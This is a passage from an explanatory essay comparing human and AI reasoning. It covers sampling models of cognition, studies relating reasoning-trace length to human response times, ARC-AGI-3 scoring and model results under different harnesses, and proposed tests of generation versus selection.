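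A simple version of their argument has two options, one of which is right. The person's evidence favours one option with probability p, and each mental sample picks that option with probability p. If every value of p is equally common, acting on the majority of the samples gives these results:

| Samples per decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 0 (a coin toss) | 50.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70.0% |
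| 5 | 71.4% |
| Unlimited | 75.0% |

The first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over a coin toss. If acting on a decision takes ten seconds and each sample takes one second, a person makes 3.6 correct decisions a minute with one sample per decision and 3.2 with three.

The conclusion depends on how much mistakes matter. If each wrong decision cancelled out a right one, three samples would be slightly better than one in this example. For a serious medical decision, many more samples would be worth the time. The argument shows only that using few samples can be a good policy, not that sampling is why people's choices vary.

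### Where hypotheses come from

Thinking of options is harder than choosing between two given ones. Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman modelled how people think of hypotheses in *Where Do Hypotheses Come From?* (2017). In their model, a person thinks of one hypothesis, then moves to a similar one, and tends to stay with the more probable ones. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of algorithms that includes the Metropolis-Hastings method Karan and Du used for power sampling. The starting point would not matter if the person could take unlimited steps, but after only a few, the hypotheses are still close to it.

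To test this, the researchers told people that a scene contained a table, for instance, and asked how likely it was to contain an object whose name begins with C. Some people saw only that question. Others saw a version that listed typical examples, such as a chair or a computer, or unlikely ones, such as a cannon or a canoe, before adding "or any other object" beginning with C. All versions ask for the same probability, but typical examples raised people's estimates and unlikely examples lowered them, as the model predicts. A person who starts from a chair soon thinks of other furniture, while a person who starts from a canoe uses their few steps on things that rarely appear near tables.

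An older explanation, that listing examples reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked, accounts for the higher estimates but not the lower ones. The sampling model also predicted that time pressure and a distracting second task would strengthen both effects by reducing the number of sampling steps, but the experiments only partly confirmed this.

### Probabilities from a handful of samples

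*The Bayesian Sampler* (2020), by Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater, applies the same idea to the way people judge probabilities. Someone who wants to know how likely rain is brings N days to mind and counts the S days on which it rained. Reporting S/N would be unwise with a small sample, because three rainy days out of three would imply that rain is certain. The model therefore assumes that people adjust the count with a general expectation about probabilities:

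estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

A larger β moves the estimate further towards one half. With five samples and β = 1, the average estimate is 79% for an event with a true probability of 90%, and 16% for one with a true probability of 2%. People's estimates tend to be too moderate in the same way.

The model also accounts for the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Suppose A has a probability of 10%, A and B together have a probability of 8%, and people draw fewer samples for the combination because it is harder to imagine. With ten samples for A and four for the combination, the average estimates are 17% for A and 22% for the combination, so the combination is wrongly judged more likely.

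A rival model by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts leaves out the adjustment and assumes instead that people sometimes misread the examples they recall. It predicts the same average judgements for single events and for combinations of events, but the two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain given that it is cold. Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments in which people judged the chances of various kinds of weather, and their model predicted the average judgements better. But which model better fitted the spread of an individual's answers depended on how many samples that person seemed to use. Researchers cannot observe these samples, so they have to infer their number from the same judgements that the model is meant to explain.

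### Few samples and a good generator

If these theories are right, people use far fewer samples than the systems that filter thousands of attempts. Choosing among four samples can add at most two bits, while choosing among the programs that Greenblatt's solver drew for each puzzle can add about 13. A person who acts on a single sample selects nothing, so the quality of their judgement depends entirely on the generator.

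Human and machine sample counts are only roughly comparable. One human sample in these studies may be a remembered day or an object in a room, while one machine attempt may be a whole program or a trace of 55,000 tokens. A person may also go through dozens of ideas while working on a puzzle for ten minutes, and a model may do the same within one trace.

Sampling theories also assume the hardest part without explaining it, which is that the mind can produce hypotheses roughly in proportion to their probability in situations it has never met. A system that can do this already has much of what people mean by intelligence. The theories therefore support Harth's picture of an unconscious generator, but not the idea that a generator combined with a selector must be unintelligent.

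### Reasoning length and response time

Response times let researchers compare how people and models divide their effort without interpreting what either says. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, reported that the length of a model's reasoning trace predicts how long people spend on the same problem. The published version, described in MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, covers seven kinds of problem. The researchers timed people but counted the tokens in models' traces, because a model's running time depends too much on its hardware. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC puzzles took the most.

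Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the correlation between the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and human response times averaged 0.57 within each type of problem and reached 0.97 across the seven types. A correlation of 0.57 means that one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. The 0.97 figure is less impressive than it looks because it is based on seven averages, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual problems.

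In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) had 1,854 people and six models decide which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. For single decisions, the correlation between people's response times and the length of the models' reasoning traces was only 0.15 to 0.19. Averaging the decisions by the types of offensive language in the two posts raised it to between 0.85 and 0.93.

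Davidson's design improves on the original in two ways. He set the difficulty in advance by giving both posts the same slur or different ones. When the slurs were the same, people took 31% longer and the models' traces were between 51% and 306% longer. The task also has no correct answer for a program to check. On open-ended problems, models seem to write fewer checks than people say aloud, but they evidently still write longer traces when a judgement is close.

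### Follow-ups with longer sentences and invented words

Longer problems take people longer to read and give a model more to restate, so length alone could produce a correlation. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, removed this influence statistically. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for something. In one of his 160 items, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The reader must decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. (The answer is the phone.)

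Item length correlated strongly (0.67) with the response times of the 120 participants. After Arthur controlled for item length, the correlations between response time and trace length ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. The best model accounted for about 35% of the variation in human times that was not noise. DeepSeek-V3, which has no training in long reasoning, had a correlation of 0.20, and R1's 0.33 was not reliably higher.

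The same items were also difficult for people and models. Participants were right 83% of the time on items that R1 answered correctly and 48% of the time on the ones it got wrong. Arthur argues that a model cannot simply have learned which abductive problems need a long trace, because these problems give no formal clue to their difficulty. But even without a formal clue, a model could have learned to write more when two explanations sound equally plausible. Davidson acknowledges this possibility for his own task.

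For three of the models, Arthur also averaged the trace lengths of 10 or 25 runs per item. The correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B, while R1's small rise could be due to chance. He discarded no runs, so this is not evidence that selection makes reasoning more human-like. He attributes the gain to less noise, as when psychologists average many people's response times. He also raised the temperature for these runs, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

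The match disappears on a task that relies on intuition about language. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) uses two Italian experiments with pseudowords, which are invented words that follow a language's spelling patterns. In the first, 60 people saw a real word such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism) and chose which of two pseudowords, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, was closer in meaning. In the second, another 60 people matched a pseudoword to one of two real words. Each experiment had 50 items.

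The researchers calculated eight correlations between human time and trace length, for two models and two prompts in each experiment. Only one, 0.28 for OpenAI's o4-mini, was statistically reliable. If the eight tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck would be 34%. R1's four correlations averaged 0.02. Chen and colleagues (not the group that studied overtraining) conclude that reasoning length does not generally correspond to human difficulty on such tasks.

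With only 50 items, a true correlation of 0.23, the lowest in Arthur's study, would reach significance only about a third of the time. The models' choices in the first experiment also agreed with people's at close to chance level, so the models may have missed the cues that made some items easier for people. The study still shows that the match depends on the task, and that the length of a model's reasoning can vary for reasons unrelated to how hard people find an item.

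### Effort learned in training

Hu and Wang varied the reasoning-effort setting of two GPT-OSS models, running each at low, medium and high on six kinds of problem. Correlations with human response times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the model and the problem, but hardly changed with the setting.

The match looks very stable, but the experiment could not show what happens when a model thinks for substantially less time, because the setting barely changed the length of the traces and had almost no effect on arithmetic. The statistical evidence was also inconclusive, favouring "no change" over "some change" by only a little more than two to one.

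Hu and Wang infer that models learn during training how much to write about each kind of problem. They cite an earlier study that compared the length of models' reasoning with human response times. The average correlation was 0.64 for models trained by reinforcement learning and 0.34 for smaller models trained on those models' reasoning traces. The smaller models copied the style of long reasoning but did not vary its length across problems as the larger ones did.

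Selection during training could produce this distribution even if the model's reasoning doesn't resemble human thought. If a problem requires at least 20 steps, every shorter attempt fails, so only long attempts earn a reward. On a three-step problem, short attempts can earn one too. After many rounds, the model will tend to write more about problems that look like the ones where only long attempts succeeded. People would also take longer on those problems, because the problems have more steps.

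If this is what happens, the match should weaken on unfamiliar problems. Palod (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, found something similar in models trained from scratch on records of maze searches. On new kinds of mazes, the length of the trace was only loosely related to the number of steps the maze required, and most of the matches were on mazes close to the training data. Large models also show odd exceptions. According to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, R1 writes about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result.

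Another detail suggests more than a habit of writing at length. Carrying a digit reliably slows people down when an addition problem is written in numerals, but not when it is written in words. The larger GPT-OSS model showed the same difference, but the smaller one did not. The match is surprisingly detailed, although a model could have learned it from text in which people work through such sums.

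### A sampler that slows down on hard problems

Even a perfect correlation between human response times and trace lengths would not show which account is correct. A machine could answer a two-choice question by drawing answers at random, one at a time, until one leads by two votes, without any estimate of how hard the question is.

Let p be the probability that a draw gives the right answer, and q = 1 − p the probability that it gives the wrong one. Take the draws in pairs. If both draws in a pair agree, which happens with probability p² + q², one answer leads by two and the machine stops. If they disagree, the votes are level again and it starts afresh. It therefore needs 1/(p² + q²) pairs on average, so

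average number of draws = 2 / (p² + q²)

| Probability that a draw is right | Average number of draws | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 98.8% |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 94.1% |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 69.2% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 50.0% |

The machine takes more draws on harder questions and gets more of them wrong, just as people take longer and make more mistakes. To reach a lead of eight votes, it would need about 10 draws if each had a 0.9 chance of being correct, and about 37 if the chance were 0.6. If the draws come from a model that has learned from human writing, the questions that split the votes will often be ones that people also find hard. The number of draws will then correlate with human response times.

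Psychologists use the same kind of rule to model people. In sequential-sampling models, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by a set amount, and the time this takes is the response time. Because the rule explains human response times well, a machine's use of it is weak evidence that the machine is not reasoning, but the rule doesn't require general intelligence either. A system with broad reasoning ability would also take longer on harder problems, so both accounts predict the correlation.

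Human response times are related to the probabilities a model gives to its answers, even when the model produces no long reasoning trace. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that people's response times were related to ordinary language models' confidence in their answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used Centaur, a model they had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. People tended to take longer when Centaur spread its predictions more evenly over the possible responses.

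In response to de Varda's results, Marin Dujmović (2026) compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can show correlated behaviour but work very differently. De Varda's group replied that it was claiming that people and models divide their effort similarly, not that they reason through similar steps.

### Successes and failures on the same puzzle

Comparing successful and failed attempts at one problem is more informative than ranking problems by difficulty. The two-vote machine, unusually, predicts that right and wrong answers to a given question take the same number of draws on average, because a matching pair of votes is equally likely to be right whether it comes early or late.

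Wang (2026) made this comparison in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, using the ARC data from de Varda's study. Neither people nor models behaved like the simple machine. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about a quarter longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were about a quarter longer than their successful ones. At comparable lengths, the models' failed traces also contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm".

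Some people seem to have given up early. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Wang suggests that people stop when more work no longer seems worthwhile, whereas models continue as if another step might still help. If so, people assess their own progress in a way that the models do not. But study participants may also quit because they are bored, and a model has no effort to save by quitting.

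A slightly more complex sampler would reproduce the models' pattern. Suppose half of its attempts start from a good approach, with p = 0.9, and half from a poor one, with p = 0.6. Its wrong answers take 3.8 draws on average and its right answers 3.0, because most errors come from the poor approach, which takes more draws. Wang's data may contain a similar mixture. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models, and the weaker ones may simply write more.

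The pattern also varied between tasks. Results on a test of intuitive reasoning went in the same direction as those on the ARC puzzles. On a test of reasoning about relations, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, but each model made only five to eight errors on that test.

### What remains in dispute

Sampling is compatible with general intelligence. If Vul, Dasgupta and the others are right, the human mind, the only system everyone agrees is generally intelligent, draws a few samples from a very good generator. Evidence that a language model samples and selects would therefore not show that it is less intelligent than people. Longer response times on hard problems would also not show that it is more like them.

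The two accounts differ on how good the generator is, how few draws it needs, and how well the system assesses its attempts. GPT-4o, which relied on thousands of programs and an external check, is very different from a person who considers a handful of ideas and notices which one fits. A model that solves new kinds of problems within a few attempts, and picks the right one without a checker, would be much closer to the person, even if each attempt were a random draw.

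## Unfamiliar games in which wasted moves lower the score

The moves a person makes in a game can be counted, unlike the ideas they consider and reject. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, uses move counts to compare people with AI systems. It consists of 135 small computer games without instructions. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people who are also new to the game.

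### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The available actions vary by game and can include pressing up to five keys, undoing a move and selecting a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Neither people nor models are told what the keys do or how to win. In one game, ls20, the player has to work out that a symbol must go through several transformations before it fits its destination.

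*ARC-AGI-3* describes how the designers tried to keep the games new by avoiding letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing video games. They also compared the games with one another. If a single program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Each game has at least six levels. The first is deliberately easy, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

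### What a wrong move costs

On ARC-AGI-1, Greenblatt's solver tested thousands of programs on each puzzle's examples, and the failures did not lower its score. An ARC-AGI-3 game has no examples. The player has to make a move to see what it does, and every move counts. The score for a completed level is

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of moves the player made and h is the human baseline. (According to the paper's text, a level can earn at most 115%, although the printed formula allows 132%.) An unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 counts twice, and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games.

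ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* includes an example. In the game ka59, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves and got no further, which earned it 2.04% for the game. The game has seven levels, whose weights add up to 28, so the level itself must have scored about 57%. That puts the human baseline at about 28 moves, since (28/37)² is 0.57. Other results on this level would have scored as follows:

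| Moves | Compared with the baseline | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Equal | 100% |
| 37 | 1.3 times | 57% |
| 56 | Twice | 25% |
| 84 | Three times | 11% |
| 140 | Five times | 4% |

ARC Prize stops a run when it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. A player who restarted after each complete 28-move plan would therefore get five attempts. Choosing among five finished attempts adds at most 2.3 bits, compared with about 13 for Greenblatt's solver. To do better, a player has to start with good plans or learn from each move.

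### Who sets the human baseline

ARC Prize brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where about ten people tried each game once. At first, the baseline was the second-best player's number of moves. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for changing this. In at least one level, a lucky early choice could decide who used the fewest moves, so the baseline depended on one person's luck. Also, no level could score above 100%, so a player who missed the baseline on one level scored below 100% overall, even after easily beating it on all the others. By April 2026, the baseline was the median number of moves among people who completed the level, and the cap on each level's score had risen to 115%. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

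ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by people, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. Its counts for the 25 public games total 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. The forum post *momom2's Shortform* likens the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI to p-hacking (choosing an analysis that gives the desired result). It objects that only successful players set the baseline and that the scoring heavily penalises anyone slower.

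Both objections are fair, and an average person would score well below 100%. But the scoring method isn't why the early models did so badly. Even if moves had not counted, Opus 4.7 would have scored only 3.6% instead of 2.04% for the one level it completed in ka59.

### Searching with a quarter of a million moves

ARC Prize ran a trial contest in the summer of 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winner, StochasticGoose, used no language model. It trained a small image-processing network during play to predict which moves would change the screen, then favoured those moves. In one public game, it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned where to click. It finished 18 levels of the hidden games with 255,964 moves, or about 14,000 per completed level, and scored 12.58%.

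Two other entries show how the scoring penalizes long searches. One made 278,158 moves, finished 12 levels and scored 3.64%. The other used a language model, finished a single level in 79 moves before its run ended, and scored 3.70%.

ARC Prize acknowledged that random search worked too well on some preview games. For the full test, it generally rejected levels that random play won more than once in 10,000 tries. It was more lenient with first levels, and random play wins one of them once in 355 tries.

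### Below one per cent

The leading language models scored close to zero at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25% and xAI's Grok-4.20 at zero. The revised baseline put Opus 4.6 first at 0.50%, but every model stayed below 1%.

ARC Prize then studied 160 replays by two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding assistants compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings. In the most common failure, a model noticed what a move did but didn't work out what it was for. In a game about painting with a bucket, Opus 4.7 knew how to turn and dip the bucket by its sixth move, but never combined the two actions to copy the target picture.

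The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves testing that idea. Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 even though it wrongly treated clicks as a way to teleport its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus 4.7 never recovered from the mistake. This resembles the problem of correct answers with invalid steps, except that here the error became apparent in the next level.

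ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 generated more ideas, including correct ones, but did not commit to them. In a game with mirrored movement, GPT-5.5's reasoning included the mirror effect but then moved on to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Harth had described the same weakness in DeepSeek's model, which generated the right idea for the card puzzle but did not identify it as correct.

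### Forgetting between moves

Part of this failure may have come from the test software, or harness, that connects a model to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but once this history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too.

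OpenAI changed both settings for its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by keeping the private reasoning and replacing the cut-off with compaction, which summarises the conversation when it grows too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Forgetting could explain why GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing. It explains Opus 4.7's mistake in ka59 less well, because the model kept its wrong theory from one level to the next.

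Changing the harness can also let human designers supply some of the intelligence. With a harness that researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet rejected harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use. OpenAI's two settings are general and available to every customer.

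### GPT-6 Astra under two conditions

Scores on the hidden games rose quickly even with the official harness. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.5%, ahead of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, and in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

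| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations.

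The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% is therefore not progress over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a very large increase.

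The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with people, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The Adapter's advantage does not seem to come from more attempts. When both harnesses solved a game at the same effort setting, the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total. Astra probably did better because it could use what it had learned from earlier moves, as in Wolf and colleagues' theory of search within a single chain of thought.

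### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median for people who finish a level, so about half of them match or beat it. Astra therefore beat the baseline far more consistently than a typical successful player.

This is strong evidence against blind sampling in the games themselves. If random play wins a level once in 10,000 tries, its chance of winning five such levels in a row, each on the first try, is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. ARC Prize found that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even after they could finish the games.

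Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it invented during play. In one game, it listed the lengths of several coloured mechanisms in one note, and in another it planned to extend one to length 3, retract a second to length 2 and then shorten the first to 1. It also recorded which cells to click for each operation. Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections.

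Such notes are better evidence of how a model works than an ordinary reasoning trace is. In the Standard harness, the model's private reasoning disappears after each move, so a plan can affect later moves only if the model writes it down or works it out again. But accurate notes don't show how the model arrived at the rules they contain.

### Attempts that cost no moves

The score in *ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning steps, tool calls or retries within the model. A model could therefore consider a thousand plans and reject 999 before making a move, and only the move would count.

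It could use the same method to learn the rules. Suppose it starts with 1,000 guesses about how a game works, and each move produces a screen that contradicts half of the remaining guesses. After ten moves, about one guess is left. The screens rule out wrong guesses, as the example grids did in Greenblatt's solver, so a few well-chosen moves can be enough to select from a large number of samples.

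A separate test, in which Astra could write and run code, shows some of this search. For a maze game with guards, Astra built a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against the screen. Such programs can try many routes without making a move in the game. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

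Even with hidden sampling, a model has to include the correct rules among its guesses, for games designed to be unlike one another and unlike existing ones. It also has to predict what each guess implies and notice when the screen contradicts that prediction. GPT-5.5 sometimes produced the right idea but failed to settle on it. If Astra samples internally, it must be much better than GPT-5.5 at choosing the right idea without help from an outside program.

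Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none", the lowest setting. If that setting turns off hidden reasoning, Astra does not need many hidden attempts before each move, but it could still have weighed options in its visible replies. Visible reasoning might also explain why "none" did better than "low" with the Standard harness, which discards hidden reasoning but may carry forward reasoning in visible replies. The published scores are not enough to settle these questions, and even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

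Selection could also have happened during training, as ARC Prize believes it did with the earlier grid puzzles. This is harder with the hidden games because they are deliberately different from the public ones, but the number of moves in a finished game does not rule it out.

### Human parity on one test

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". According to The Next Web, OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare that the age of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had begun. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop replied that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

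ARC Prize accepts that Astra made real progress towards generalisation, but said when it launched the test that a top score would not prove general intelligence. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result, whereas real problems are often more open-ended. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra still falls well short of that with this harness.

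Its definition requires a system to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, and moves are only one measure of efficiency. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Prices are a poor measure of thinking, but Astra was not cheap to run even though it made few moves.

Astra scored 61 at launch on a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, The Next Web reports. It made up fewer facts than its predecessor and did better on long office tasks, but did worse at banking support and scientific programming. A general improvement in reasoning should have helped with most of these tasks, so the jump in the game scores probably reflects a narrower gain in exploring, remembering and planning.

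## Tests that could tell the two accounts apart

GPT-6 Astra's scores do not show how many plans it rejected before each move, or how many attempts its developers discarded in training. Researchers can learn more by changing one part of a system at a time and measuring the effect. They have already run parts of the five tests below, usually for other purposes and often without human participants.

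### Swapping the generator or the selector

In this test, researchers weaken the generator while keeping the selector fixed, then weaken the selector while keeping the generator fixed. If the reasoning ability comes mostly from selection, a good selector should largely make up for a weaker generator, given enough attempts, but a weak selector should ruin the results. If the ability comes from the generator, weakening the selector should matter much less.

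Suppose a selector accepts every correct attempt and rejects some of the wrong ones, and the system submits a random accepted attempt. With enough draws to include a correct attempt, two invented generators would score as follows:

| Wrong attempts rejected | Generator right 2% of the time | Generator right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 80% |
| 25% | 2.6% | 84% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 89% |
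| 75% | 7.5% | 94% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The weak generator needs a nearly perfect selector to be useful, while the strong one hardly needs a selector. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes a suitable design for programming problems. One selector accepts every program, three reject roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and the rest use public tests, private tests or both.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, ran both halves of the test with language models as judges. They drew 64 attempts per problem from each of 15 models. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-27B beat the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points. When GPT-4o filtered both models' attempts, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. On full sets of problems, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between weaker and stronger generators.

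Weak generators gained more because their mistakes were easier to spot. The judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Replacing GPT-4o with a much weaker judge made little difference for strong generators, mainly because neither judge helped them much.

The main confound is that a judge can do the reasoning itself. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the attempt with their own solution, so GPT-4o may have supplied reasoning that Gemma2-9B lacked. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reduces this problem by combining many weak judges. With models of about eight billion parameters, its system came within 1.6% of a majority vote among attempts by 70-billion-parameter models. A program that only checks answers would be a cleaner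 selector, because it cannot solve the problems itself.

### Counting attempts on the first and tenth problems

A system that learns should find later problems of a new kind easier than the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten problems share a hidden rule, and that a sampler without memory and a learner each need about 500 attempts to solve the first. On the tenth, the sampler still needs about 500, but the learner needs 20. The learner's success rate per attempt has risen from 0.2% to 5%, a gain of 4.6 bits. If both systems use the same selector, that gain must come from what the learner retained. The selection account predicts little of this carry-over, while the general-ability account predicts a lot.

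In a single sequence, a lucky result can look like learning, because the sampler has a 3.9% chance of solving the tenth problem within 20 attempts. The chance that it does so in five separate families of problems is less than one in ten million.

The tenth problem may also simply be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, control for this by giving the same system the same problem with and without its earlier experience. They express the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

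normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

In one of the six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of these queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

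The best system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view, achieved 25.4% of the possible gain across the six tasks. Systems with special memory software generally did worse. The models often repeated early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

Carry-over can also come from reusing files or knowing the expected format. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five AI agents sequences of related machine-learning tasks, most with a 30-minute limit. Some runs kept the agent's files and conversation from one task to the next, and others started each task afresh. The tasks differed enough that an agent could not resubmit an old solution.

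Agents with experience led by an average of 24 points out of 100 a quarter of the way through the time limit, and by 1.2 points at the end. Most of the benefit came from producing a first working solution sooner or from that solution being better. Experience did not make any agent more efficient at improving on its first solution.

In a further experiment, the agents started each task afresh but received notes from relevant earlier tasks, notes from unrelated tasks, or no notes. Compared with unrelated notes, relevant notes improved the first solution for three of the four agents reported, but did not reliably improve the final result. The agents therefore carried over something from earlier tasks, but much less than the invented learner does. Thirty minutes may be long enough for an agent without experience to catch up, so counting attempts would be more informative than comparing final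 scores.

Older models gave equally mixed results. In *EvaLearn* (2025), models worked through sequences of seven related problems with feedback on their earlier answers. Five of nine models were more accurate this way than when they solved the problems separately, and four were less accurate. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 10.5 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 9.3.

Researchers could also ask a system to explain its first solution to itself before it continues. *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) reviews experiments in which explaining helped students most on problems that went beyond what they had studied. A sampler without memory would gain nothing from explaining its solution, but a system that can extract a rule from its own success might.

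### New combinations of familiar steps

A system that has learned steps it can use anywhere should be able to combine them in new ways, an ability researchers call compositional generalisation. They test for it by withholding some combinations during training and presenting them later. A system that gets each of two steps right 90% of the time should get a new combination of them right about 81% of the time, if the errors are independent. A system that gets 80% of familiar combinations right but only 5% of new ones has learned the combinations rather than the steps.

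Repeated sampling would hide this failure. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, a hundred attempts will include at least one correct answer 99.4% of the time, so researchers have to compare single attempts.

Researchers also have to rule out overlap with the training data. They can invent operations with meaningless names, withhold specific combinations, and compare the model's performance on familiar and new combinations of the same length. If the training text is public, they can search it for the combinations. Otherwise, they have to create the problems after training ends, and even then a similar problem may have appeared in the training data under another name.

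In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version of such a test, in which models transform strings of letters. They distinguished skills, such as a single transformation, from routing, which determines which earlier result the next step uses. They trained the models on short chains and tested them on longer chains and new arrangements. The models learned the necessary steps by imitating worked solutions, and reinforcement learning then enabled them to recombine those steps.

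When the researchers left a step out of the reinforcement learning, training the models on that step alone did not teach them to use it in combinations. The models needed training on combinations that contained it. A person who learns a new operation can often use it in a longer calculation straight away, so this result suggests that the models' ability is narrower. But the models learned from rewarded attempts how to recombine steps, so passing this test would not rule out a role for selection in training.

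### Do selected attempts make human mistakes?

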